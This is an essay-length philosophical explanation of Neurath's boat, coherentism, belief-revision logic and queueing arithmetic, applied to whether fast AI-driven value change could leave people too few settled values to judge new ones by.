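# The pace of AI-driven value change and Neurath's boat

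## What is Neurath's boat, and how does it apply to values?

Neurath's boat is an analogy from the philosophy of knowledge, named after the Austrian economist and philosopher Otto Neurath (1882–1945). He compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. The sailors have no dock, so they can replace only part of the ship at a time while the rest keeps them afloat.

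The comparison also fits values, if a value means a lasting commitment about what is good, right or important, rather than a passing preference or an opinion on one policy. People judge a new value largely by how well it fits with the others they hold. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives the comparison practical importance. If a whole society takes advice and arguments from the same few AI systems, many values might shift in a short time, and people might then have too few unchanged values left to judge the changes by. Whether that could happen, and whether slowing the change would help, depends in part on what the comparison requires.

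### Neurath's ship

Neurath was working in economics when he first used the image of the boat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he earned his doctorate in Berlin with work on the economic history of antiquity, developed a theory of war economies from a study of the Balkan wars, and in 1919 headed the planning office of Bavaria's short-lived socialist government. He later became a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid knowledge of metaphysics. Thomas Uebel, who wrote the introduction to Neurath's *Economic Writings* (2004), counts five uses of the image, from a long 1913 article on the methods of war economics to Neurath's last monograph on social science in 1944.

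Neurath's view of economics helps explain the image of the boat. According to *Between History and Theory* (Poettinger, 2014), he thought that no science could or should start again from scratch. He believed that economists from Aristotle to Adam Smith still had something to contribute, and that an idea an earlier generation had rejected might turn out to be valid in a new form or a narrower field.

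Neurath gave the fullest version in *Anti-Spengler* (1921, English edition 1973), a reply to Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West*. In it, the sailors can never start afresh from the bottom. When they remove a beam, they must replace it at once, using the rest of the ship as support. They can use old beams and driftwood to give the ship an entirely new shape, "but only by gradual reconstruction". Neurath sets no limit on how much the ship may change and treats no beam as permanent; he rules out only changing everything at once.

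Neurath was criticizing René Descartes, who in the seventeenth century had compared knowledge to a building and proposed to tear it down and rebuild it from the ground. Descartes's plan is a form of foundationalism, the view that some beliefs are secure by themselves and support all the others. Neurath's sailors have no ground to build on because, in his analogy, no belief is secure by itself.

In *Protocol Sentences*, Neurath (1932) used the ship image to argue against Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Vienna Circle. Carnap had suggested that science could start from "protocol sentences", plain reports of observation that need no checking. Neurath replied that no such starting point exists. He wrote that scientists compare a new sentence with the system they already have, and if the two conflict, they may discard the sentence or alter the system until it is consistent again. Even an observation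 report can be discarded. Neurath imagined a scholar called Kalon who writes with both hands at once. The left hand records that he saw nothing in the room but a table, and the right hand records that at the same moment he saw nothing but a bird. The two reports cannot both be kept, but consistency alone does not settle which one should go, or whether both should. The same will be true of two values that conflict.

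In the same paper, Neurath uses a second, less famous image of a sorting machine whose gears are the accepted laws and facts. A bell rings when somebody feeds in a sentence that contradicts them, and one must then replace the sentence or "rebuild the entire machine". Taken literally, this would permit the wholesale replacement that the ship image seems to forbid. But in the 1932 ship passage, Neurath mentions only the lack of a dry dock and of the best materials. His explicit requirement that the rest of the ship support the repair comes from 1921.

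### Quine's version

The American philosopher W. V. Quine popularized the image. *Rafts, Boats, and Cruise Ships* (Verhaegh, 2015) dates Quine's first public use of it to a 1950 paper, in which he denied that people are stuck with the conceptual scheme they grew up in. They can change it plank by plank, though they have nothing else to keep them afloat while they do. Quine seems to have borrowed the image more than the philosophy. In a 1986 letter, he wrote that Neurath had not influenced him appreciably and that he had developed the view on his own.

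Quine (1960) put Neurath's sentence about the sailors at the front of *Word and Object* and added a point Neurath had left unsaid in 1932, that the boat stays afloat because every repair leaves "the bulk of it intact". His reason was that words go on making sense through a change of theory because speakers change how they use them gradually enough to avoid a rupture. The point matters for values too. If someone's use of "fair", "harm" and "duty" all changed in the same month, it would be hard to tell whether they had changed their mind about fairness or had started to talk about something else.

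Like Neurath, Quine restricted how inquiry can proceed but not what it can conclude. Inquiry has to begin with ordinary things like desks and stones, but he allowed that it could end in a theory on which, strictly speaking, ordinary physical objects do not exist. He also thought that some planks are harder to shift than others. In a 1949 text quoted by Verhaegh, Quine names two rules for repairing a system of beliefs that has run into trouble: make the whole as elegant as possible, and disturb as little of it as possible. He infers that the more central a principle is, the more it resists change, and he regarded this as a matter of degree.

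### From beliefs to values

Neurath and Quine were writing about science. Neurath did not believe that science could determine what people ought to do, and he thought someone still has to decide after all the calculations are done. Moral philosophers did most of the work of extending the metaphor to values, relying on two ideas that need defining.

Coherence is the degree to which a set of commitments is consistent and its members support one another. Coherentism is the view that a commitment is justified by its fit with the rest, without any foundation beneath them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a loose form of coherentism to Neurath and quotes his 1931 criterion that a statement counts as correct if it fits into the totality of existing statements "that have already been harmonized with each other". The word "already" implies that a new statement is tested against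 statements that people have previously checked against one another.

The moral counterpart is reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. John Rawls introduced the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For example, a family might settle its disagreements by vote. Everyone thinks this is fair, and it works for holidays, dinner and the colour of the kitchen. Then three of the four members vote that the eldest daughter must stop going to religious services. She objects, and on reflection the others do too, because they are far surer of her right to follow her conscience than they are of majority rule. So they narrow the rule to cover only what the family does together, and leave matters of conscience to each member. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) recounts Rawls's own example,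 which has the same structure but concerns a state, where majority rule gives way to freedom of conscience.

Adjustment can also go in the other direction. Suppose the father feels that the youngest child's vote should not count when the child disagrees with him. He can't find a principle supporting this that he would accept in any other matter, so he gives up the feeling and keeps the principle. The method doesn't settle in advance whether the feeling or the principle should give way. But as Brophy explains, Rawls wanted to begin only from "considered" judgments, those a person makes when calm and informed, and to set aside those that come from haste, pressure or self-interest.

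The philosopher Norman Daniels later distinguished a narrow form of the method from a wide one. Narrow reflective equilibrium only fits principles to judgments, which may just make a family's prejudices more consistent. The wide form also draws on background theories, such as what psychologists know about how children mature or what social scientists know about how groups treat dissenters. Daniels added an independence constraint, which requires that the evidence for these theories come largely from sources other than the moral views they are used to test.

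We rely more on coherence to test values than to test theories in physics. Neurath let scientists discard an observation report, but new reports keep coming, and most of them don't depend on the theory being tested. In ethics, the nearest thing to an observation is a considered judgment about a case, and that judgment depends on the person's values. Background theories and the experience of living with a decision do provide some outside pressure.

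Descartes and Neurath were closer on practical matters than their images of the building and the ship suggest. Descartes never proposed to demolish his values. In the *Discourse on the Method* he remarks that a man who pulls down his house needs somewhere to live during the work, so he adopts a provisional morality of obeying the laws and customs of his country and sticking to his decisions, as a traveller lost in a forest should keep walking in one direction. In January 1913 Neurath gave a lecture in Vienna on those lost travellers, arguing that thinking, as well as action, requires such provisional rules.

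### The piecemeal condition and three quantities

Neurath's beams and Quine's "bulk" express the same requirement, that most commitments stay in place while a person revises a few. This may be called the piecemeal condition. It protects no particular value. When the household narrowed its rule about voting, it relied on its respect for conscience, its belief that every member counts equally, and its sense of what a family is for. It could question any of these next year, with the new voting rule among the commitments it holds fixed. The argument for the condition is that testing a commitment for coherence requires something settled to test it against. Some philosophers reject the condition and think that people can sometimes start afresh.

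People who worry about fast moral change often run together three quantities that the condition keeps apart. One is the total change, the difference between the values at the end and the values at the beginning. Another is the rate, the number of values that change in a year. The piecemeal condition directly concerns neither of them. It concerns the number of changes open at once, meaning values that have changed and that the person has not yet tested against the rest. That number depends on the rate and also on the adjustment time, which is how long it takes to test a changed value against the others and settle the conflicts. On average:

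changes open at once = rate of change × adjustment time

The same arithmetic gives the number of customers in a shop from how many come in per hour and how long each stays. An invented example shows how much the quantities can differ. Three people each have forty values, and each ends up replacing thirty of them.

| | Total change | Rate | Adjustment time | Open at once, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
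| Changes over sixty years | 30 of 40 | 0.5 a year | 1 year | 0.5 |
| Changes over three years | 30 of 40 | 10 a year | 1 year | about 10 |
| Changes over three years, settles each quickly | 30 of 40 | 10 a year | 5 weeks | about 1 |

All three people end up equally far from the values they began with, and distance alone would not stop Neurath's sailors from making any of the three changes. Only the person in the middle row is in difficulty, because a quarter of their values are unsettled at any moment. The person in the bottom row changes just as fast but has hardly more values unsettled at once than the person who took sixty years. Someone whose values all shift during a bad winter and return by spring shows no net change, but for some weeks had almost no settled values to rely on.

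So speed matters only relative to adjustment time. A rate of change that would overwhelm one person or society may be harmless to another that argues things through faster, and an influence that slowed reflection without changing the rate would also increase the number of open changes. Counting values is crude, because values overlap, some are far more central than others, and there is no agreed list of them. But imprecise counting doesn't undermine the distinctions between rate, adjustment time and the number of open changes, since these concern what is being measured.

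### The circle between people and AI

AI bears on the piecemeal condition because people and AI systems can influence each other. Brophy describes how people's values get into a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model first learns from vast amounts of human writing and absorbs the values and prejudices in it. Human raters then rank its answers, developers train a second model to predict those rankings, and they adjust the first model until its answers score well. Some developers also write a "constitution", a set of principles the model uses to criticise and correct its own drafts. The system could in turn influence people's values. Somebody might ask it what they owe an ageing parent or a dishonest colleague, come away with a slightly different idea of loyalty, and later write some of the text, or supply some of the rankings, from which the next system learns.

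If people's values shape the systems and the systems shape people's values, the process looks circular, and agreement between the two seems to prove very little. Quine considered a similar objection in 1952, that physics would rest on physics if the evidence for it consisted of physical effects on the senses. Verhaegh reports that he accepted the circularity "with Neurath". Coherentists in ethics give a similar answer. They hold that mutual adjustment is acceptable as long as each adjustment has to fit the whole set of beliefs, including the parts that neither side has just changed. Daniels's independence constraint is meant to ensure that such parts exist. Brophy wants more adjustment on the machine side. He criticizes the constitutions of 2025 for staying fixed, and wants hard cases to be able to change the principles as well as the reverse.

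The answer works only if enough of a person's other values and beliefs stay unchanged. When a chatbot alters someone's idea of loyalty, they can still check the new idea against their friendships, religion or profession, and against their memories of earlier quarrels. But if the chatbot has also recently altered their views on most of those matters, the new idea may fit those views simply because both came from the chatbot, and the fit is then much weaker evidence that the idea is sound.

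## Why would changing many values at once weaken the test of coherence?

If a new value fits a person's other values, that counts in its favour only if it might have failed to fit. From this comes an argument for the piecemeal condition, in four steps:

1. People test a changed value mainly by comparing it with the other commitments they hold.
2. The comparison is informative only if they have reasons for those other commitments that don't depend on the change they are testing.
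3. They usually have no such reasons yet for a commitment that has itself just changed.
4. So each further change open at once leaves them with fewer commitments to compare with, and the comparison becomes less informative.

### What people use unchanged values for

When the family narrowed its voting rule, it saw the conflict because it respected conscience. Its belief that everyone counts equally was a reason to keep voting on shared matters, and its sense of what a family is for helped it decide where to draw the new line. If the family had also come to think, in the same few months, that conscience matters little and that families exist to carry out joint decisions, the vote against the daughter would have been consistent with its other values, and nobody would have seen anything to repair.

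Scientific tests have the same structure. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a woman taking a pregnancy test. The result bears on whether she is pregnant only if she assumes a good deal about how the test works. She already has good reason to trust the test, so the pregnancy is "under test" and the assumptions are "in use". If she also came to doubt the test, the result would tell her little about whether she was pregnant or whether the test worked.

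Verhaegh replies, on Quine's behalf, that this division is practical and not logical. When a prediction fails, logic shows only that something in the whole set of assumptions is wrong. Astronomers explained the puzzling orbit of Uranus by finding a new planet, Neptune, but they explained Mercury's by giving up Newton's law of gravity. The mismatches alone were not enough to determine which kind of repair to make, so astronomers had to rely on the rest of what they knew, including how far they could trust their telescopes. A person whose values conflict is in the same position, and each value that changes moves from "in use" to "under test".

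### Ten commitments

To put numbers on this, we can use the definition of coherence in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997). A positive link connects any two commitments that support each other, a negative link connects any two that conflict, and each link has a weight. The person accepts some commitments and rejects the rest. A positive link holds if they accept both commitments or reject both, and a negative link holds if they accept one and reject the other. Coherence is the total weight of the links that hold.

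In this invented example, a person has ten commitments that all support one another, which gives 45 positive links, each with a weight of one. Changing a commitment means rejecting it for a replacement. Assume for now that the replacements support one another as strongly as the old commitments did. A link then breaks only when it joins a new commitment to an old one, so changing k commitments together breaks k × (10 − k) links.

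If k of a person's ten values have changed, each new value conflicts with the 10 − k old ones and agrees with the k − 1 other new ones. Reversing just one change repairs 10 − k links and breaks k − 1. This improves coherence unless the new value has support from outside the ten, such as evidence or experience, that outweighs (10 − k) − (k − 1) = 11 − 2k links.

| Changed together | Links broken | Old values each new one conflicts with | New values it agrees with | Outside support it needs |
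|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | more than 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 1 | more than 7 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 2 | more than 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 3 | more than 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 4 | more than 1 |
| 6 | 24 | 4 | 5 | none |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | none |

Suppose a person has ten values, and new values agree with one another but conflict with the old ones. A value that changes alone faces a demanding test of coherence. If it changes along with four others, it faces hardly any test, and once six have changed, the new values need no support from the old ones. Each of the four old values then agrees with three others and conflicts with six, so replacing it improves coherence too. Someone who conscientiously resolves the conflicts one by one will therefore replace all ten values, and every step will look like an improvement.

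If five of the ten commitments change, every commitment, old or new, agrees with four others and conflicts with five, so the outcome depends on which one the person happens to reconsider first. Thagard and Verbeurgt found a similar weakness in the simplest of the five procedures they compared, which takes the elements one at a time. It can accept the worse of two rival hypotheses because that one came first. They thought it might still describe, to some extent, how people with limited attention and memory reason.

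The same arithmetic appears in models of memory. *Rate-based Recurrent Networks* describes a network of simulated neurons that stores a single pattern. The network recovers the pattern if fewer than half of its units start out wrong, because the correct majority outweighs them. If more than half start out wrong, it settles into the exact opposite pattern, a "reversed state" that is just as stable.

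The person could instead consider all the changes together. If six of the ten values have changed, reversing all six changes would repair 24 links, but so would replacing the remaining four values. Considering the changes together removes the bias towards the new values but makes the two options equal, because ten new values that support one another are exactly as coherent as the ten old ones.

### Matched values and outside evidence

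The example assumes that the new values match. Suppose instead that they come from unrelated sources and clash with each other as much as with the old values. Reversing one change then repairs its 10 − k links to old values and breaks nothing. The outside support needed to keep a new value falls slowly, from the equivalent of more than nine links for a single change to more than four when six values have changed, and some is needed as long as any old value remains. The person would also notice that something was wrong, since six such changes break 39 of the 45 links.

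So the argument applies mainly when someone adopts several new values together that already fit with one another. This will seldom happen to people who read widely and argue with many others. It might happen to someone who converts to a political or religious movement, or who takes advice on everything from a single AI system.

The example also leaves out evidence. It is what Thagard and Verbeurgt call a pure coherence problem, in which only the links count. In practice, coherence programs favor some elements, such as the results of observations, though even these can be rejected if they fit badly enough with everything else. Suppose experience supports each old value with a weight of four links, and doesn't support its replacement. New values then need further support until eight have changed, instead of six. The old and new sets also no longer tie, since the old one now scores 85 and the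 new one 45.

This suggests an objection to the argument's second step. The procedure Thagard and Verbeurgt favour uses an artificial neural network that gives every element the same small starting value, then adjusts them all together in repeated rounds until they stop changing. No element has to be held fixed while another is tested. They use this to answer the old charge that coherentist reasoning is circular, and the procedure works well in practice. Networks built from episodes in the history of science and from legal cases, some with more than 150 propositions, settled in fewer than 200 rounds. If people can reason like that, it isn't obvious why most of their values have to stay fixed.

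People probably can't check the coherence of many changing values thoroughly. Checking every way to accept or reject just 100 elements would mean comparing more than 10³⁰ combinations, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general problem belongs to a class for which nobody expects an efficient exact method. People therefore need shortcuts, such as holding most elements fixed. More importantly, adjusting everything together finds a coherent set of values but gives no reason to prefer it to another equally coherent set. Choosing between them requires some elements to have support that doesn't depend on their fit with the rest, which Thagard and Verbeurgt concede is harder to find in ethics than in science.

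The argument does need to change in response to the objection. The test must rely heavily enough on sources that the influence has not altered. Unchanged values are the most familiar such source, but the test can also rely partly on facts and lived experience.

### Adding time

Changing values slowly helps only if people use the time to resolve the conflicts that each change creates. If someone changes one value this year and another next year without resolving the conflicts, the second value has the same eight conflicts and one agreement as if both had changed on the same day. Once the family had narrowed its voting rule, the rule and the family's respect for conscience supported each other again, and the family could use both to judge the next change. So k in the example should count only the changes that are unsettled at the same time, not every change a person has ever made.

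Multiplying the rate of change by the adjustment time gives that number, on average, because of a theorem about queues known as Little's law, after John Little, who published a proof in 1961. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains why it holds. While a customer stands in a queue, and so adds one to its length, that customer is also adding to the total time spent waiting. The proof counts that total in two ways. For values, let N be the number of changes in a period of length T, and let A be the total time that all of them spend unsettled. Then:

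average number open = A/T = (N/T) × (A/N) = rate of change × adjustment time

If each change takes half a year to settle, two changes a year leave one unsettled at any time on average, and twelve leave six. In the ten-commitment example, a new value needs outside support worth more than nine links when one change is unsettled, but no outside support when six are.

Little shows that the law is exact over any finite period, regardless of how unevenly items arrive or in what order they leave. But the law describes averages, and the test depends on how many changes are open at a given moment. If six changes are spread evenly over a year and each takes half a year to settle, three are open throughout. If all six come in the first week of January, the average for the year is still three, but six are open until July.

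The law also applies to each kind of change separately. A person who makes ten small changes a year, each taking a week to settle, has about 0.2 changes open on average. A person who makes one deep change a year, each taking three years to settle, has three open. Counting only the number of changes per year would make the first person look far more unsettled than the second.

Little points out that if the arrival rate is fixed, the only way to shorten the queue is to shorten the wait. For values, that would mean helping people think changes through faster. But the wait could grow as changes accumulate, because someone with many open changes has fewer settled values to check each one against. Suppose, again for illustration, that settling a change takes five months plus one month for every change open at the time. Two changes a year still leave one open. Six a year leave five open, where a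 constant six-month settling time would have left three. At twelve a year, the backlog keeps growing. If adjustment times behave like this, a moderate increase in the rate could do much more damage than multiplying the rate by a fixed settling time suggests.

### Values that come in groups

The least realistic part of the example is the assumption that every value supports every other. Suppose the ten values fall into two groups of five, say about family life and about politics. Within each group every value supports every other, but only one link joins the two groups, so there are 21 links in all. Changing one value breaks four links, or five if it is at the end of the link between the groups. Replacing a whole group changes half of the person's values but breaks only the one link to the other half.

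A group of five can also tip toward the new values after fewer changes than the full set of ten. Once three of the five have changed, each of the two old values agrees with one other member and conflicts with three. In the fully linked set of ten, three new values would each still need outside support worth more than five links.

People normally have separate groups of beliefs. Although Quine held that all of science is connected in principle, Verhaegh quotes him as accepting that in practice scientists can revise "widely separate areas" independently. Logicians even consider a theory of belief change defective if it rules this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief without affecting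 the other.

The piecemeal condition has to apply to the values connected with the ones that change, rather than to all of a person's values taken together. A person could keep nearly all of their values and still have nothing to test a new set of political values against, if none of the values they kept were relevant to politics.

People also differ in how tightly their judgments are linked. Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* with two imaginary supporters of Donald Trump. Alice and Bob both think he is charismatic, honest and competent, then learn of a mistake he has made. Alice's judgments are closely linked, so she has to dismiss the news or revise her other judgments of him as well. Bob's are loosely linked, so he can decide that Trump is less competent without changing his other judgments. Dalege and colleagues then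 analysed surveys of 18,795 American adults from presidential elections between 1980 and 2012. People more interested in politics had more tightly linked judgments of the candidates, and tighter links went with more stable attitudes that better predicted how people voted.

That supports the idea that links make judgments harder to change, at least for opinions of politicians, which are shallower than values. It doesn't show that tight links make people better judges, since Alice would be as slow to accept a true report of incompetence as a false one.

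### Central values and minimal change

Links also differ in strength, so two people with the same number of open changes can be in very different positions. Suppose one of the ten commitments, perhaps a religious faith, has a link of weight five to each of the others, while the remaining links keep a weight of one. If the person keeps the faith, new values need outside support until eight of the other nine commitments have changed. If the person has lost the faith, and something outside the ten keeps them from returning to it, the other new values need no outside support once three of the other nine have changed, or four commitments counting the faith.

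Quine advised disturbing the system as little as possible, partly to protect such central commitments. He called this the maxim of minimum mutilation. Logicians later tried to make the idea exact, and their standard theory is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The model grew partly out of attempts to describe changes in legal norms, so applying it to values is plausible, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who apply it to norms have had to modify it extensively.

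In the AGM model, a person who accepts a new belief gives up enough old ones to stay consistent, choosing them by a ranking called entrenchment. Beliefs that are more useful in inquiry or deliberation rank higher, so a person should generally give up a belief about a single fact before a belief in a law of nature. Logicians have extended the model to cover giving up several beliefs at once, so the logic allows simultaneous change, but the person still needs a ranking. The original model covers only one revision, and logicians still disagree about how the ranking itself should change over a series of them. This is a serious gap for values, because the ranking is partly made of values. Thinking that honesty matters more than loyalty is itself a value, and an influence that changes someone's view of honesty and loyalty can also change how they rank the two.

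The idea of a minimal change is also less clear than it sounds. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott argues that the AGM model is not a theory of minimal change, though logicians have often described it as one. He proves that when a new belief contradicts the old ones, no acceptable result is closer to the starting point than any other, if being closer means differing on a smaller set of beliefs. He also shows that the model can require keeping the less entrenched of two beliefs and dropping the more entrenched one.

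In Rott's most useful example for fast change, someone learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and then that Fred is not a bird after all. Under a strict policy of minimal change, they stop believing that Fred is red, though nothing has cast doubt on his colour. The policy gives each new belief the lowest possible rank, so recent beliefs are the first to go in the next conflict. A person with six recently changed values who followed such a policy could lose several good ones the next time something clashed. Liberatore (2023), in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, similarly finds one very conservative method right in some cases and wrong in others. Keeping changes small is sensible when most of what someone believes is sound, but it isn't evidence that the old beliefs are true or that the old values are good.

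### Why there is no universal threshold

In the first example, coherence began to favour the new values at six changes out of ten. The threshold was three within a group of five, four when a central commitment was among the changes, and eight when that commitment did not change or experience favoured the old values. When the new values clashed with one another, coherence never favoured them. Nobody has mapped a real person's values well enough to show which case applies, and it probably differs from one part of life to another.

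Psychologists' models of belief add more unknowns. The model in *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (2021) gives each pair of beliefs its own link strength and has a temperature setting that scales all the links together. In *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (2023), a person who meets a belief that clashes with their own may resist it, or may accept it and change an old one. How easily they accept it depends on two numbers in the model, one for the strength of social pressure and one for the person's need for coherence. These models describe what people tend to do to avoid inconsistency, not whether they have good reasons for the resulting beliefs.

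Counting links between pairs also misses some conflicts, as Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge. Take three rules: never lie, keep other people's secrets, and answer every question your children ask. Any two of these are compatible, but all three together will eventually conflict. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026) uses a model that scores links in groups of three, so how well one belief fits depends on two others at once. Changing many values at once reduces the number of these three-way checks faster than the number of pairwise ones. Someone who changes one value out of ten can check it against nine settled values and 36 pairs of them. If they change five, they can check each new value against five settled values but only ten pairs.

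Quine tried several times to make his rules for revising beliefs exact, and eventually gave up. In 1995 he wrote that "no general calibration of either conservatism or simplicity is known," and he saw no hope of a mechanical procedure for weighing one against the other.

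## Must revision be piecemeal?

Nobody has found an exact rule for revising beliefs, but a psychology paper, *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017), proposes an approximate one. It tries to explain how people work out what causes what, given that they can't consider every possible explanation. Three events allow 25 patterns of cause and effect, four allow 543, and five allow 29,281. Nobody compares that many theories, so people must take a shortcut, and the paper proposes that they repair one theory a piece at a time.

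If they are right, the piecemeal condition describes how people already think. It doesn't follow that people ought to think that way, since many common habits of reasoning are bad.

### The ship as an algorithm

In the model, a learner holds a single picture of how the parts of a system affect one another, plus whatever evidence has come in since that picture last changed. When new evidence arrives, the learner does the following:

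1. Add it to the recent evidence.
2. Pick one possible link and decide whether to add, remove, reverse or keep it, taking all the other links for granted.
3. Repeat the second step some number of times, then stop.
4. If the picture has changed, forget the recent evidence and start collecting again.

The number of repetitions varies at random around an average, λ, which differs from person to person. A second parameter sets how strongly the learner prefers the likelier option for each link. When it is zero, the changes are random, and when it is very high, the learner always takes the likelier option.

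The longer the search, the less of the old picture survives. If the learner picks at random among n possible links and takes an average of λ steps, the chance that a given link is never reconsidered is e^(−λ/n). With three possible links, that chance is about 61% for an average of 1.5 steps and below 1% for an average of 15. Short searches therefore end near where they started, while the result of a long search depends mainly on the evidence and hardly at all on the starting point.

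The image of the ship combines two separate ideas, that we revise one piece at a time and that most of the old picture survives. In a long search, the learner follows Neurath's rule at every step, changing one link while relying on the others, yet may have an entirely different picture by the end of the afternoon. The new picture is trustworthy because the evidence stayed the same throughout the search, not because most of the old picture survived. If the evidence is thin, many pictures fit it, and a long search only moves from one to another.

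The model also gives a reason for stopping early that is unrelated to coherence. The learner discards evidence after using it, so the old picture is the only record of what it learned from that evidence. A long search driven only by recent evidence erases that record. Values may work similarly. Someone who distrusts flattery may have forgotten every incident that taught them to, and if they drop the attitude because they can't remember a reason for it, they lose the lesson too. But a prejudice picked up at school can also outlast any memory of where it came from.

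However, a learner who makes only small changes, and only when they are improvements, can get stuck with a picture that is better than anything one change away but worse than something quite different. The old values in the ten-commitment example are stuck in this way, because changing any one lowers coherence even if replacing all ten together would be better. A learner can escape by searching for longer or by sometimes accepting a worse picture temporarily. A norm that forbade both would preserve mediocre values as well as good ones.

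### What 370 people did

Bramley and colleagues compared the model with the behaviour of 370 people in three experiments. Each participant saw a few grey circles on a screen, representing the parts of an unknown device. They could switch any circle on or off, leave the rest free, and see which of the free ones lit up. After each test they drew arrows to show what they thought caused what. The devices were unreliable, so connections sometimes failed and circles sometimes lit up by themselves. The first experiment had 139 participants and devices with three parts. The second had 120 and added devices with four parts. The third had 111 students, who weren't told how unreliable the devices were.

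In the second experiment, participants had to redraw every arrow after each test without seeing their previous drawing, so they couldn't save effort by leaving old arrows in place. On the four-part devices, they still changed only 1.7 links on average between drawings. The average was 2.9 for simulated learners who drew a fresh model each time, with probability proportional to how well all the evidence supported it, and 4.0 for random drawing. The median search lengths that best fitted people's behaviour in the three experiments were 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8, so a typical participant reconsidered one or two links after each test.

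Small changes are what a Neurath-style learner would make, but other strategies produce them too:

| Strategy | What the learner does | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-sample | Keeps the current picture until something surprising happens, then may draw a new one from all the evidence so far | 102 |
| Neurath's ship | Reconsiders a few links, each in light of the others | 85 |
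| Simple endorsement | Draws an arrow from whatever they switched on to whatever lit up, ignoring the rest of the picture | 80 |
| Random local edits | Changes a few links regardless of the evidence | 70 |

Neurath's ship fitted the data best overall, though simple endorsement was close behind and fitted better in the third experiment. The count of 85 Neurath-style learners is probably too low, because the researchers' method often misclassified simulated learners of this kind as people making random edits. Even so, the strategy that fitted the most individuals allows people to replace their whole picture at once. Simple endorsement is just as awkward for a coherentist, because people who follow it revise in small steps without checking each step against the rest of what they think.

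The third experiment checked this more directly by asking participants how sure they were of each link. If they were relying on the rest of their theory, their confidence should have tracked the link's probability given their other links more closely than its overall probability. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.17, too close to tell apart. So there is good evidence that people change their theories a little at a time, but much weaker evidence that they test those changes against the part they leave unchanged.

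All of this concerned causes, not values. Each device had three or four parts and a right answer, which participants usually learned after finishing with the device. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about a value such as loyalty. The researchers also concede that some people may have been able to take in such a small device as a whole, but nobody can do that with a set of values.

### Repairs that need a dock

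Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that the image is false because a shipwright can replace planks only in a dock, and sailors who pulled one out at sea would sink. They suggest that Neurath didn't know this because he spent most of his life in a mountainous country far from the coast.

They are right that some repairs can't be made at sea. When the *Endeavour* struck a reef in 1770, James Cook's crew slowed the leak by hauling a sail packed with wool and oakum over the hole, but they had to beach the ship to mend the planks. The piecemeal condition, however, depends on what we can learn by comparing commitments, so the argument would be the same if Neurath had written about renovating a house with the family still living in it.

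If some repairs need a dock, it matters whether people have one. A dock for values would be somewhere a person could set aside all their commitments and still have something to judge by. Zovko and Renić quote the German philosopher Paul Lorenzen, who came close to saying such a place exists. In his version there is no land, but our ancestors could swim. They built a raft from the wood they had, and later generations turned it into a comfortable boat. To understand our own thinking, Lorenzen said, we should imagine ourselves back in the water and work out how we could have built the boat. People who lost all their considered values would presumably still feel pain and hunger, love their children and know how to work together. That might be enough to build a raft, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a new ship was better than the old one.

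The British philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks we can replace our beliefs bit by bit but can never step back from all of them at once, because there is "nowhere else to stand".

Zovko and Renić's complaint about standards is more serious. Neurath let the agreement of scientists decide which statements to keep. Zovko and Renić answer that scientists first need some idea of truth and good judgment, or their agreement has no support except itself. The same could happen with values if a person's standards for judging them changed at the same time. Neurath would probably reply that standards can be rebuilt too, like the boat's other timbers. In his 1944 version of the image, the sailors alter even the skeleton of the ship, turning a roundish hull into a more fishlike one. That reply works as long as people don't revise a standard while they are using it to judge something else.

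### Does logic favour small changes?

Logic gives the piecemeal condition little support. Rott argues that "minimal change" is hard to define. He also points out that the AGM model of belief revision permits what he calls amnesic changes, in which someone learns a fact that contradicts their beliefs and keeps only that fact and its logical consequences. For example, a man who learns that his train isn't running, after believing it was, could also lose unrelated beliefs, such as what his own name is, without breaking any AGM rule.

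Rott considers several ways to rescue the idea that rational people change their beliefs as little as they can. One is to count only the true beliefs they lose, since there is no point in preserving false ones. But he proves that a person who lost as few true beliefs as possible would have to end up with an opinion on every question, including those on which they had none before.

Another is to treat the ranking of beliefs as part of what a person should preserve. This is the policy under which someone stopped believing that Fred was red, and it can also lead people to keep old assumptions that they should doubt. Suppose someone believes that Barney is either French or Flemish. They learn that he isn't French, conclude that he is Flemish, and then learn that he isn't Flemish either. The sensible response is to doubt the original assumption. Someone who always changes their ranking as little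 as possible will instead keep that assumption, drop what they learned first, and conclude that Barney is French.

Schulte (2001), in *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, offers a better definition of minimal change. He borrows from economics the idea that an outcome is optimal if nothing could improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. A change is minimal in this sense exactly when it satisfies three rules, but together these are weaker than the AGM rules, so they are unlikely to give anyone a stronger reason to revise slowly.

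Rott says he is neither for nor against conservatism as a norm. His results count against the view that rational people must change as little as possible. The piecemeal condition is weaker than that view. It requires only that people leave enough in place to test the change, so they could meet it while changing far more than the minimum.

### How much has to stay?

Quine's early work suggests that testing any belief involves nearly all the others. In 1951 he wrote that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science." If so, a large change to any of our beliefs might spoil every test.

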